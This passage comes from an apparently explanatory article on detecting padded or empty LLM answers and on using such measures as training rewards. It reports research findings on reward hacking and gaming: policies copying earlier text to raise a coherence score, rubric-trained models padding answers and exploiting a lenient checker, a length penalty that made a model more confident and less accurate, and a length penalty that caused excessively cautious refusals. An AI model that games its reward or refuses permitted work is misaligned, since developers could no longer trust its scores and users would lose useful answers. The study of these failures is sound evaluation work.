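| GPT-5 | 8% | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 0.25 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| o3-mini | 7% | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Human editors | 34% | – | – | – |

GPT-5's precision of 38 per cent is hardly better than chance, because 34 per cent of texts picked at random would be slop by the editors' standard.

The models' kappas with the editors were near zero, but so were the editors' kappas with each other. By that measure, GPT-5 agreed with the editors about as well as the editors agreed among themselves. The difference in rates is clearer evidence of a fault in the models, because they passed most of what the editors rejected.

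When Shaib and colleagues asked GPT-5 about one code at a time, it made the opposite error and found low density in every news article in the test, while the human readers had marked it in 32 per cent. The paper also gives GPT-5 an F-score of 0.90 for identifying which articles had the fault, which is hard to reconcile with those rates, since a judge that flags every article when 32 per cent have the fault would score about 0.48. In any case, GPT-5 seldom found the same passages as the readers. They had highlighted only 26 per cent of the text it highlighted for low density, and it found 8 per cent of the text they had highlighted.

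With the full guide and no examples, GPT-5's highlighting had a precision of 0.14 and a recall of 0.11, and adding five worked examples barely changed either figure. Qwen-7B, a much smaller model, reached a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.30 after training on marked passages. This suggests models can learn the task to some extent, but a developer would still have to check most of the output by hand.

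All of these models are from 2025 or earlier. More recent judges penalise padding in matched pairs, so they might also do better here. That isn't guaranteed, because it is easier to notice that one of two similar answers contains filler than to decide whether a single article has too much of it.

### A reward model trained on editing

Another approach is to learn from experts' edits. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used 1,282 paragraphs written by language models, each paired with a version edited by a professional writer. Both versions had quality scores from 1 to 10. The editors removed clichés, awkward phrasing and redundant explanation, and added specific detail, so their changes concerned substance as well as style.

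The resulting *writing-quality reward model* scores a paragraph or chooses the better of two. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested it on 4,729 human judgments from five collections. The table compares its accuracy with that of GPT-4o and Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text.

| What the pairs contain | Reward model | AI detector | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and model text | 99.8% | 100.0% | 7.5% |
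| Long stories by people and models | 80.6% | 72.6% | 56.2% |
| Model drafts and expert edits | 72.6% | 56.5% | 37.8% |
| Two human texts | 67.3% | 47.3% | 47.7% |
| Two chatbot answers, judged by the public | 51.0% | 48.4% | 55.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 65.0% | 40.9% |

The reward model's average of 74.3 per cent makes it look better than it is. An AI detector got a perfect score on the first collection, so it is possible to do well there just by choosing the human text. Without that collection, the reward model's average falls to about 68 per cent. On chatbot answers, which are closest to the question here, it did no better than chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the public's votes are noisier than experts' judgments, which may partly explain this result.

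GPT-4o agreed with the experts only 7.5 per cent of the time, far below chance. More than nine times in ten, it chose the model's text over the human text that the experts preferred.

Without seeing the reward scores, nine professional writers then ranked sets of three texts: a model's first draft, a random revision, and the one of 20 revisions that the reward model scored highest. The highest-scoring revision had the best average rank, 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the first draft. The experts and the reward model agreed on 66 per cent of preferences. An individual expert preferred the higher-scoring text only 55 per cent of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, and 80 per cent of the time when they differed by more than three points.

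The scores also seem to depend on content. When prompts for literary passages gave about 30 words of detail, the models' median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6. With 150 to 200 words of detail, the newest models reached about 7. But the details came from passages by award-winning authors, and Chakrabarty and colleagues had retrained the reward model with other paragraphs by such authors as examples of a perfect 10. The more detailed prompts may have raised the scores by making the models' texts resemble such authors' writing, and not only by adding content.

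Shaib and colleagues applied the reward model to their own texts. Its scores correlated at only 0.25 with the slop verdict on news and 0.15 on answers to search questions. Their correlation with the number of highlighted faults was 0.48 on news but only 0.19 on the answers. Length is one likely reason for the low correlations on the answers, which averaged 55 words, while the reward model learned from paragraphs of 150 to 400 words. The answers were also factual, whereas the training paragraphs included a good deal of fiction.

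### Why a single answer is too short for idea density

Short answers are a problem for idea density even when a program counts every idea correctly. The measure is a proportion, like the share of voters who support a party, and a small sample gives an unreliable estimate of a proportion. For a density of p in a sample of n words, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

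For a 200-word answer with a density of 0.50, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/200), or about 0.07. The model's typical density could therefore be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.57. The densities of the 14 economics documents that Covington compared, from news reports to central bankers' speeches, spanned only 0.10.

The formula treats words as independent, but grammar makes them more regular. A preposition, for example, usually has a noun after it. *Minimizing variability in language sampling analysis* checked the formula against 37,705 comments that Australian women wrote about their health. The actual variation was about 90 per cent of what the formula predicts, which reduces the margins slightly.

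| Words in the sample | Margin by the formula | Margin reduced by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 55 (an average search answer) | ±0.132 | ±0.119 |
| 200 | ±0.069 | ±0.062 |
| 871 (an average news article) | ±0.033 | ±0.030 |
| 2,400 | ±0.020 | ±0.018 |

CPIDR has printed a margin of this kind beside every score since version 5.1. Covington points out in the manual that users can ignore it if they only want the density of one text, because the program has counted every word in that text and there is nothing left to sample. The margin matters when someone uses the text to judge the writer, or treats a difference between two answers as more than chance variation in wording, as a developer does by marking down an answer for scoring 0.46 when another scored 0.52.

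Repeated samples from the same people show how large such accidents can be. *Propositional Idea Density in written descriptions of health* followed five women in their seventies and eighties who answered the same question about their health every three years. One woman's density ranged from 0.441 to 0.623, a spread nearly twice that of Covington's documents. Some of her answers were very short, and her health or mood may have changed too, so the spread is not good evidence that her writing style varied as much as a news agency's differs from a central banker's.

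Comparing two answers is harder still, because both scores are uncertain. *Minimizing variability in language sampling analysis* gives therapists a threshold for deciding whether a patient's density has really changed. The following formula reproduces its worked examples:

threshold = 1.96 × √(0.81 × [p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂] + 2 × 0.017²)

The 0.81 is the square of the 90 per cent correction, and 0.017 is the standard deviation from one occasion to the next. Densities of 0.50 and 0.40 differ by 0.10, which is below the threshold of 0.132 for samples of 100 words each and just above the threshold of 0.099 for samples of 200 words each.

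Averages over many answers are much more precise. Suppose a developer gives the same 500 prompts to a model before and after training, and every answer has about 200 words. Chance variation in wording gives each answer's idea density a standard deviation of about 0.032, so the difference between two answers to the same prompt has a standard deviation of about 0.045. The average difference over 500 prompts then has a standard error of about 0.002 and a margin of about ±0.004. Training may also affect some prompts more than others, which would widen the margin, so the developer should calculate it from the actual differences. The developer could still use idea density to detect a modest change in the model's average style, although not to grade a single answer.

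### Length-controlled win rates

Win rates from an LLM judge are also averages over many prompts. AlpacaEval, a widely used test, had GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The test was easy to game by changing how much detail a model was asked to give. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50 to 64.3 per cent when they asked the model for as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9 per cent when they asked it to be concise.

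Their remedy resembles the adjustment that Chatbot Arena made to its public votes. They fit a formula that predicts the judge's preference from three things:

P(model's answer preferred) = sigmoid(model effect + length effect × tanh(d) + instruction effect)

Here d is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by the standard deviation of such differences. The function tanh levels off at 1, so an enormous difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The instruction effect allows for some requests being harder for one model than the other. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero to calculate what the win rate would have been if the answers had been equally long.

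In an invented example that omits the instruction effect, the model effect is 0.2, the length effect is 0.8 and the answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the predicted win rate is sigmoid(0.2 + 0.61), or 69 per cent. Without the length term it is sigmoid(0.2), or 55 per cent, so the extra length adds 14 points.

The correction worked well against simple changes in length, narrowing the baseline model's win rates to between 41.9 per cent for concise answers and 51.6 per cent for detailed ones. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although chance could account for the difference (p = 0.07). Agreement with Chatbot Arena doesn't show that the corrected win rate rewards substance, because the site's voters may favour answers that merely look good.

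The length correction doesn't remove preferences that are unrelated to length. If a model replaces two facts with two generalities of the same length, the length term doesn't change, and a judge biased toward generalities will still reward them. Dubois and colleagues mention that biases toward lists and toward the judge's own writing also remain, and suggest adding terms for them. That would work for lists, which a program can count, but a term for vagueness would need a reliable measure of vagueness, which developers lack.

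Like Chatbot Arena's adjustment, the correction can penalise useful detail, and it created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were good and about as long as the baseline's. The formula treated the poor results as an effect of the answers' short length and raised the win rate from 3.7 to 25.9 per cent. A penalty on large length effects reduced it to 12.2 per cent, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

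### A defensible evaluation check

No single measure here can certify that an answer has substance, but several of them together can show a developer where to look. Suppose that the aim is to find out whether a round of training has made a model's answers emptier. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Fix a set of several hundred prompts in advance, covering the kinds of question that users ask, and collect answers from the model before and after training with the same settings.
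2. Collect good human answers to similar questions, and keep separate baselines for each genre and length.
3. Run several measures that detect different faults, such as word count, repetition, claim density and a test of whether the answer fits the question.
4. Compare the two answers to each prompt, and report the average change for each genre with its margin of error.
5. Flag the answers that changed most, mix them with a random selection of the others, and give them to expert readers who don't know which model wrote which answer or why it is in the pile.

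Using the same prompts matters because an answer about tax law and a birthday message call for different idea densities. If the mix of prompts changed between the two tests, the averages could change even if the model wrote exactly as before.

Baselines need to match the model's answers in length as well as genre. *Register variation across text lengths* found that, in a large sample of Reddit comments, the frequency of grammatical features changes with comment length, even among longer comments. Idea density depends on these frequencies, so training might shift the density of answers just by making them longer. Comparing the trained model's answers with human answers of similar length would help separate the effect of length from other effects of training.

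Several measures are needed because each can give a bad score for reasons other than padding. Longer answers may contain more information, and a fall in claim density may mean that the model is explaining its claims more fully, which a beginner could welcome. If answers grow longer and more repetitive while the number of distinct, relevant claims stays the same, padding is the most likely explanation. A change in idea density adds little evidence, because padding can raise or lower it.

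The editors in the slop study could hardly agree on an overall verdict, so readers should answer narrower questions: which sentences could be deleted without losing anything, and whether the answer contains something specific to the question it was asked. Subject experts are better placed than copy-editors to answer the second question. At least two people should read every answer, after practising on a few and discussing their differences. The developer should publish how often each reader marked each fault, because an average can hide differences as large as those in the slop study.

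Reading only the flagged answers would conceal the empty ones that the measures missed, though it would save money. In an invented example, the measures flag 50 of 500 answers, and readers judge 30 of those empty. The readers also check 50 of the 450 unflagged answers and find 10 empty. At that rate, about 90 of the unflagged answers are empty, so the measures found only 30 of roughly 120 empty answers.

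The reading is affordable at this scale. Shaib and colleagues paid their editors 35 to 45 dollars an hour, and the editors took 4 to 7 minutes to mark a short answer. At 7 minutes per answer, three people could each read those 100 answers in a total of 35 hours, for about 1,200 to 1,600 dollars.

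## What happens when a measure becomes a training reward

Using a measure only to evaluate finished answers doesn't change the model. If a developer also adds the measure to the reward, training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more common, whatever the reason for their higher scores. The model can therefore learn to exploit the measure without access to its formula.

Several of the experiments below use a training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and each answer gets an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training encourages it:

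advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

Because of the division, small differences can matter as much as large ones. The highest-scoring answer gets an advantage of 1.73 whether the rewards are 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 or 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.90. If a group of answers would otherwise get the same score, one extra adverb could decide which of them training encourages.

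### What the formulas would reward

A text with P ideas in W words has an idea density of P/W. Adding a word that counts as an idea, such as an adverb, raises the density to (P + 1)/(W + 1) whenever P is less than W. Adding a noun, which doesn't count as an idea, lowers it to P/(W + 1). A policy rewarded for idea density would therefore get a higher reward by adding adverbs and dropping names.

The sentence about loft insulation has 4 ideas in 12 words, a density of 0.33. The policy could raise this to 0.57 by writing "Insulation sharply and permanently cut the bill", which has 4 ideas in 7 words but omits the loft, the gas and the 210 pounds. It could also keep the original sentence and add the empty one about fuel costs after it. The density would then rise to 0.55, with 17 ideas in 31 words, because adding any passage denser than the existing text raises the average.

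Similarity between neighbouring sentences is even easier to raise, because repeating a sentence exactly adds a pair with a cosine of 1. In the invented example, the three-sentence answer about the cost of mineral wool had an average similarity of 0.45. Repeating its last sentence once would raise the average to 0.63, and repeating it eight times would raise it to 0.89.

Rewarding the number of claims would favour answers that split one claim into several or invent new ones. A fact-check would catch some invented claims but not trivial true ones. Adding "Lofts exist" to the insulation sentence raises its claim density from 3 claims in 12 words (0.25) to 4 in 14 (0.29), unless a relevance check rejects the new claim.

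A length penalty has the opposite danger, because it teaches the policy to leave out sentences that the reward model scores low, whether or not they are padding. Suppose the penalty subtracts 8 points for every 100 tokens, or 2 points for a 25-token sentence. Including a sentence of that length then raises the total reward only if the reward model adds more than 2 points for it. If the reward model adds 1 point for a warning about ventilation and 3 for a confident opening of the same length, the policy will learn to drop the warning and keep the opening.

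These predictions come from arithmetic, and a real reward would include other terms that might prevent the worst cases. No published training run appears to have rewarded idea density or the raw similarity of neighbouring sentences. But researchers have trained models on another coherence score, on checklists of required content and on length penalties, and the results mostly match the predictions.

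### Nonsense essays for automated graders

The closest historical case, which involved no training, is a program called BABEL. Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built it with students in 2014. It takes up to three keywords and generates a grammatical but meaningless essay. Given the word "privacy", it produced sentences such as "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent." A commercial grading program gave that essay 5.4 points out of 6. BABEL essays also got high marks from e-rater, which the testing company ETS uses to help mark graduate admissions essays.

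The sentence would also score high on idea density. By a hand count, it has at least 8 ideas in 13 words, or 0.62 ideas per word, a higher density than that of any of the economics documents Covington compared.

In 2018, ETS researchers responded with a filter that flags BABEL essays. This is a reasonable defence against students who download BABEL, because its style stays the same. The filter would be less useful in training, because it does not fix the grading program's weakness. A policy that lost reward for BABEL's style could shift to another kind of empty essay that the filter does not recognise.

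### Coherence as a reward

Early work on coherence rewards was encouraging. In 2018 Antoine Bosselut and colleagues trained a network to recognise the usual order of steps in recipes, then used it to reward a model that wrote recipes. People generally preferred its recipes to those from a model trained only to imitate existing ones. Recipes suit this approach because their steps have a natural order and the title and ingredients determine much of the content.

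*Align to Structure*, by Zae Myung Kim and colleagues (2025), extended the idea to essays and summaries of long documents. One version rewards surface features of clear organisation. Another compares how parts of the text relate to each other, such as by contrast or explanation, with the patterns typical of human writing. Kim and colleagues report better results than with ordinary preference training. The second version should give little reward for repeating a sentence, because people rarely organise essays that way. But a vague essay can have the same pattern of contrasts and explanations as a specific one.

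Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *READ More than What You See*, because they also trained models without their safeguards. Their model writes audio descriptions, the short narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. Its main reward is overlap with a human-written description. The coherence reward is the average log probability that a small language model, trained on audio descriptions, assigns to the new description's words given the descriptions before it.

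Words from earlier descriptions are easy to predict, so a policy could earn this reward by copying them. To prevent this, Fang and colleagues exclude from the average any sequence of three or four words that also occurs in the earlier descriptions. They also withhold the coherence reward from descriptions that have too little in common with the human version. The table gives results on a set of film clips with and without these safeguards. The last column is the percentage of descriptions that a program could match with the right scene out of five neighbouring ones. Guessing would give 20 per cent.

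| Training | Similarity to human descriptions | Matched to the right scene |
|---|---|---|
| No coherence reward | 32.4 | 36.5% |
| Coherence reward, copying allowed | 31.7 | 34.7% |
| Coherence reward, no accuracy requirement | 30.0 | 35.7% |
| Coherence reward with both safeguards | 33.7 | 38.0% |

Without the rule against copying, the coherence reward made descriptions less specific to their scenes, as expected if the model was repeating itself. The differences are only a few points, perhaps because the reward had a small weight, but their direction matches the arithmetic.

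Even the full version shows signs of copying. When the model also received the real descriptions of earlier scenes, its matching rate fell from 38.0 to 34.2 per cent, while the rate for the model trained without a coherence reward fell only from 36.5 to 34.9 per cent. The ban covers only exact runs of words, so the model may still have borrowed content in other ways. Fang and colleagues also report that the full version is more coherent, but they measured this with the same small language model that supplied the reward. A higher score shows that training worked, but it is little evidence of whether listeners would find the narration easier to follow.

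The same study shows that a reward can produce vague writing even when no human rater with a preference for smooth prose is involved. When Fang and colleagues removed a reward for matching the length of the human description, the model began to write short, generic descriptions, which could overlap with the human version with little risk of obvious errors. On a second set of films, its score for describing the right actions was 28.1, compared with 35.4 when the length reward was in place.

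### Rewarding long documents

Length is something to reward when users ask for long reports or stories. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained a model to write documents of thousands of words using three rewards:

- The length reward depends on a target range that another model predicts for each request. For a 3,000-word essay, the range is 2,700 to 3,300 words. Any length within it earns the full reward of 1, while 1,350 words earn 0.5. Above the range, the reward falls gradually.
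- The writing reward comes from a reward model trained on human preferences between pieces of writing.
- The format reward checks that the model plans before it answers, and penalises passages that are too similar in meaning.

The penalty for similar passages is there because a model can easily reach the target length by writing nearly identical paragraphs, as Wu and colleagues point out.

When rewards have different scales, the one with the widest range can dominate the total. Wu and colleagues therefore normalise each reward within its group of answers before averaging the three equally. This prevents length from outweighing quality, but it can also give a trivial difference in format as much influence as a large difference in writing.

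During training, the model's Elo rating on a set of 100 writing requests rose from 200 to more than 600. It reached about 1,200 when the model planned its answer first, and about 1,400 when it had also been trained on more books, reports and papers beforehand. These gains came from the three rewards together, so they don't show how much padding the repetition penalty prevented. Wu and colleagues built the writing reward model from Qwen2.5-72B, which also judged these comparisons, so the two could easily overrate the same kind of prose. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the writing reward doesn't cover detailed factual accuracy.

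### An editor that learned to delete

Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues (2026), in *RLDE*, used automatic measures to train a program that edits essays by English learners. At each step, the program leaves a sentence alone or inserts, deletes or replaces up to five words. It then gets this reward:

reward = 0.40 × gain in readability + 0.35 × fall in perplexity + 0.25 × gain in grammar − 2.0 × loss of meaning − 1.5 × loss of length

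A standard formula measures readability and gives better scores to text with short words and sentences. The program counts a loss of meaning when the sentence embeddings of the paragraph before and after the edit have a cosine similarity below 0.85, and a loss of length when the paragraph keeps less than 80 per cent of its words.

Parkar and colleagues also trained a version without the penalty for loss of meaning. Its readability gain was larger, at 14.2 points instead of 10.1, because it deleted so much that only 55 per cent of the text remained. Choosing by readability alone would have favoured this version, even though the share of successful corrections fell from 56.2 to 18.5 per cent.

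The length penalty apparently didn't prevent this, probably because it compares each draft with the previous one, not with the original. Paragraphs in the test essays average about 65 words, so deleting five words leaves 92 per cent, well above the limit. An editor can make many such cuts over successive drafts without penalty. A penalty based on the original text would measure their combined effect.

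Parkar and colleagues deliberately kept two coherence scores out of the reward. These are the average cosine between neighbouring sentences, and the cosine between the last sentence of one paragraph and the first of the next. They reason that an editor trained on these scores could raise them by inserting phrases such as "Furthermore, in addition" or by repeating key words. Instead they computed the scores after training, on 350 complete essays:

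| Version of the essays | Cosine of neighbouring sentences | Human rating of coherence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.612 | 2.8 |
| BART-base | 0.628 | 3.4 |
| Levenshtein Transformer | 0.635 | 3.6 |
| GECToR | 0.645 | 3.9 |
| RLDE | 0.724 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4 | 0.738 | 4.6 |

The cosine score and the human raters ranked the six versions in the same order. None of the editors had been trained on the cosine, so this is good evidence that it can track coherence when nobody is optimising it. But the original essays were full of learners' mistakes, so this comparison, too, is between broken and sound text and doesn't test whether the score can tell padded essays from concise ones. The comparison is also not fully independent of training, because the reward uses the same embedding model to measure loss of meaning.

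A reward for idea density would have punished the program for a good edit that removed only padding. The program changed "The overall quality of the report was very extremely bad and confusing" to "The overall quality of the report was poor and confusing". By a hand count, this lowers idea density from 7/12 (0.58) to 5/10 (0.50).

The perplexity term rewards predictable words, so it risks favoring a vague phrase like "a lot of money" over a specific one like "210 pounds". Human raters gave the edited essays 4.9 out of 5 for preserving meaning, so this doesn't seem to have caused much harm here, at least when edits are limited to five words and changes in meaning are penalized.

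### Checklists that lengthen answers

The closest test of the prediction about claim counts comes from training on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an answer should meet. Lamparth and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a particular fact or step. Longer answers to the same prompt met more of these criteria, but length was not linked to meeting criteria that reward the absence of something, such as an error. Training on the rubrics made answers longer.

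Judges who didn't see the rubrics rated the trained model 1.07 points higher than the original on completeness, on a scale from 1 to 7, but lower on factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. These figures come from a single training run.

Part of the problem was that the language model checking the answers gave credit for partly meeting a criterion or mentioning a related topic, and the policy learned to exploit this. Mahmoud and colleagues had stronger judges review the criteria that the checker newly credited, and the share the judges rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. Claim counting relies on the same kind of checker, so a policy trained on claim density could probably learn similar tricks.

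### Balancing the data and penalising length

Developers have tried to stop answers from growing longer by balancing the preference data, so that the longer answer wins no more often than the shorter one. Lamparth and colleagues collect evidence that balancing can remove useful information along with the bias. In a 2024 study by Singhal and colleagues, it lowered a reward model's accuracy on one set of human preferences from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Yuyan Bu and colleagues found a smaller loss of 3.2 points on the same data in 2025. Errors more than doubled on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

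Bu and colleagues also trained a policy on the balanced reward model. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 before this training. GPT-4o compared them with answers from a policy trained without balancing, and chose the balanced policy's answer 25 per cent of the time and the other policy's 45 per cent of the time. GPT-4o may have favoured longer answers, but that can't explain the drop in the reward model's agreement with people.

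Bu and colleagues' own method rewards length more on prompts that call for a long answer and less on others. The resulting policy wrote 228 tokens on average, compared with 261 for the ordinary policy, and won 37 per cent of comparisons and lost 28 per cent. This was again a single run, but the approach makes sense, because a question about a capital city needs a shorter answer than a request for a business plan.

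Lamparth and colleagues tested a direct length penalty. They trained a small Llama model with GRPO, and the reward was a Skywork reward model's score minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They did four runs at each of three values of λ, then tested the models on multiple-choice questions and on general-knowledge questions that require a written answer. With each written answer, the model also gave its confidence.

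| Result | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy, written answers | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The larger penalty shortened the answers by 17 per cent, as intended, but accuracy on written answers fell from 0.56 to 0.41 and the model's stated confidence rose. Training without a penalty caused neither problem. A developer who tracked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed both.

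Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. Reward models tend to score a confident tone more highly, and hedges add length. They argue that the policy dropped its hedges under the length penalty, which both reduced the penalty and raised the reward model's score. This is a plausible explanation for the rise in confidence, but not for most of the fall in accuracy. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and a more confident tone shouldn't make a model lose factual knowledge. The penalty may have harmed written answers in some other way. The size of the loss in accuracy is uncertain, since the 95 per cent interval for accuracy at the larger penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52. Lamparth and colleagues used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and they didn't check how often the models refused to answer.

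A length penalty can have other side effects. When Miao and colleagues (2025) applied a penalty of the same form to three larger models, they found excessively cautious refusals, which suggests that the outcome depends on the model and the reward. In a 2023 experiment with separate rewards for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, giving more weight to relevance shortened the answers and lowered the other two scores.

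### Why a fixed test can miss the problem

Developers usually test a corrected reward model by checking whether its scores still rise with length on a fixed set of answers. Even if they don't, the correction can fail on the new answers that the policy writes. A simplified version of a case that Lamparth and colleagues analyse shows how.

Suppose that a model's answers vary in length and confidence, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two have a correlation of ρ. The reward model gives *a* points per unit of length and *b* points per unit of confidence. Training balances the reward against a cost, β, for moving away from the original model. The average answer then shifts by:

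change in length = (a + ρb) / β

change in confidence = (b + ρa) / β

Let a = 1, b = 0.5 and β = 1, and suppose the model's longer answers tend to hedge more (for example, ρ = −0.5). Training then raises length by 0.75 but leaves confidence unchanged, because the reward for length also encourages hedging, which exactly cancels the effect of the reward for confidence. If a is set to zero to remove the length bias, training instead lowers length by 0.25 and raises confidence by 0.5, because the same reward for confidence is no longer offset.

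If length and confidence were unrelated in the original model, ρ would be zero, and confidence would rise by 0.5 with or without the correction. Whether the correction has a side effect therefore depends on the policy, even when the reward model and the correction are the same. A fixed set of answers contains no information about the policy, so it can't be used to predict the side effect.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. Correcting a reward can improve answers without side effects, shift the policy to another bias, or remove something useful. No score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish these outcomes, even if it includes the true quality of every answer. Developers can distinguish them by comparing the answers the policy writes under the original and corrected rewards, provided they measure both true quality and the other biases. Measuring the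 other biases is difficult because nobody can list them all in advance.

Accuracy at ranking answers also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose a model is equally likely to write two answers, their scores are 1 point apart, and β is 0.5. After training, the model writes the higher-scoring one 88 per cent of the time. If a correction halves all the scores, the ranking stays the same but that share falls to 73 per cent. A correction can therefore appear to reduce a bias just by weakening the whole reward.

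Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published attempts to correct such biases reported enough to rule out substitution. Five of the methods lowered quality in at least one setting. Twelve others improved the policy's answers on the quality measure used, but their papers did not fully report what else had changed.

### Removing verbosity from a reward model

*One Bias After Another*, the study in which Fein and colleagues compared concise and padded answers to mathematics problems, also offers a repair that needs no retraining. A reward model converts an answer to a long list of numbers, *h*, before it computes a score. Fein and colleagues average these lists for padded correct answers and for concise correct answers to the same questions, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to a length of 1, is a direction *p* that represents verbosity. The repair removes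 that direction from every answer:

repaired h = h − (p · h) p

If each list has only two numbers, with h = (3, 4) and p = (1, 0), the repaired list is (0, 4), so the score can no longer depend on the first number.

The repair reduced the accuracy gap between concise and padded correct answers, both in the older model that favoured padding and in newer ones that penalised it. Accuracy on concise answers did not fall. Working in both directions makes the method more useful than a fixed length penalty, which would have made the newer models worse.

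Lamparth and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later tested the repair by using each reward model to select the highest-scoring of 64 answers. They compared it with a *calibration* method that estimates how scores rise with length across all prompts and subtracts that trend. The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems for which the selected answer was correct.

| Reward model | Original | Verbosity removed | Calibrated |
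|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 32.8 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 71.5 | 71.3 | 67.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 68.3 | 68.5 | 68.3 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 71.9 | 71.9 | 71.3 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 65.8 | 65.7 | 66.2 |

Removing verbosity helped the older model and made almost no difference to the others. On general requests, the answers chosen after the repair had a higher length-controlled win rate than the original choices for four of the five models, but won only 46.2 per cent of the time for the fifth, the AllenAI model.

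The calibration reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all the general requests. That is the wrong test for a reward model that picks the best of 64 answers, because it compares answers to the same prompt. Among those answers, the average correlation, ignoring its sign, rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Three of the models went from scoring longer answers higher to scoring shorter ones higher.

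Picking from 64 answers applies much less pressure than training, so it is not yet known whether a policy trained on the repaired models would write better answers. The repair also corrects only one bias and, like any other such correction, could lead to substitution. Fein and colleagues found that the same technique reduced the preference for a confident tone, so one could try removing both directions at once. The technique did not reduce the preference for flattery, which doesn't seem to correspond to a single direction.

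### Uses that put less pressure on the measure

A developer can use a measure to filter training text instead of rewarding a model's output. Filtering is safer because it can only select from existing documents, and most of their writers weren't trying to score well on idea density. But it still favors text that the measure scores too high. A filter for high density would rank the nun's circular sentence about Notre Dame above the one that gave a date and place of birth. Filtering also stops being safer if the model writes the documents and the developer filters and retrains repeatedly, because tricks that raise the score become more common in every round.

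A reward model can learn a preference from examples in matched pairs, such as those Bharadwaj and colleagues used to repair reward models. The measure itself is then not part of the reward, so the policy can't raise its score by exploiting the formula, though it can still exploit whatever the reward model learned from the pairs.

If a measure has to be in the reward, capping it limits the harm. The length reward in *LongWriter-Zero* is flat across the target range, so a policy that has reached 2,700 words gains nothing by writing more. A similar rule for repetition could penalise similarity between neighbouring sentences only when it exceeds the level in good human answers. If that level were 0.45, the answer that restates the price of mineral wool, at 0.62, would lose points, but an answer at 0.30 would gain nothing by repeating itself. The policy could still add repetition up to the limit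 without penalty. Caps on repetition and length also don't penalise a sentence that is fresh and concise but irrelevant, so a check that uses the question, as FLIP does, would help.

A measure kept out of training can still warn developers of problems. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking correctness and at least the length, confidence and sycophancy of the policy's own answers, and repeating the test with a second starting model from a different family. To detect padding, a developer would also track repetition and the number of distinct, relevant claims. If the reward rises while these measures get worse, something has gone wrong, even if the developer doesn't yet know what.

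A held-out measure stays independent only as long as nobody uses it to choose between models. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on the measure. If their scores are normally distributed, the winner can be expected to score about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. Some of that lead may be luck, and some may come from padding that the measure rewards. Choosing between versions optimises for the score much less strongly than training on it does, but a team that chooses this way for every release will gradually select for the measure's faults, and will need another measure or human readers to detect them.
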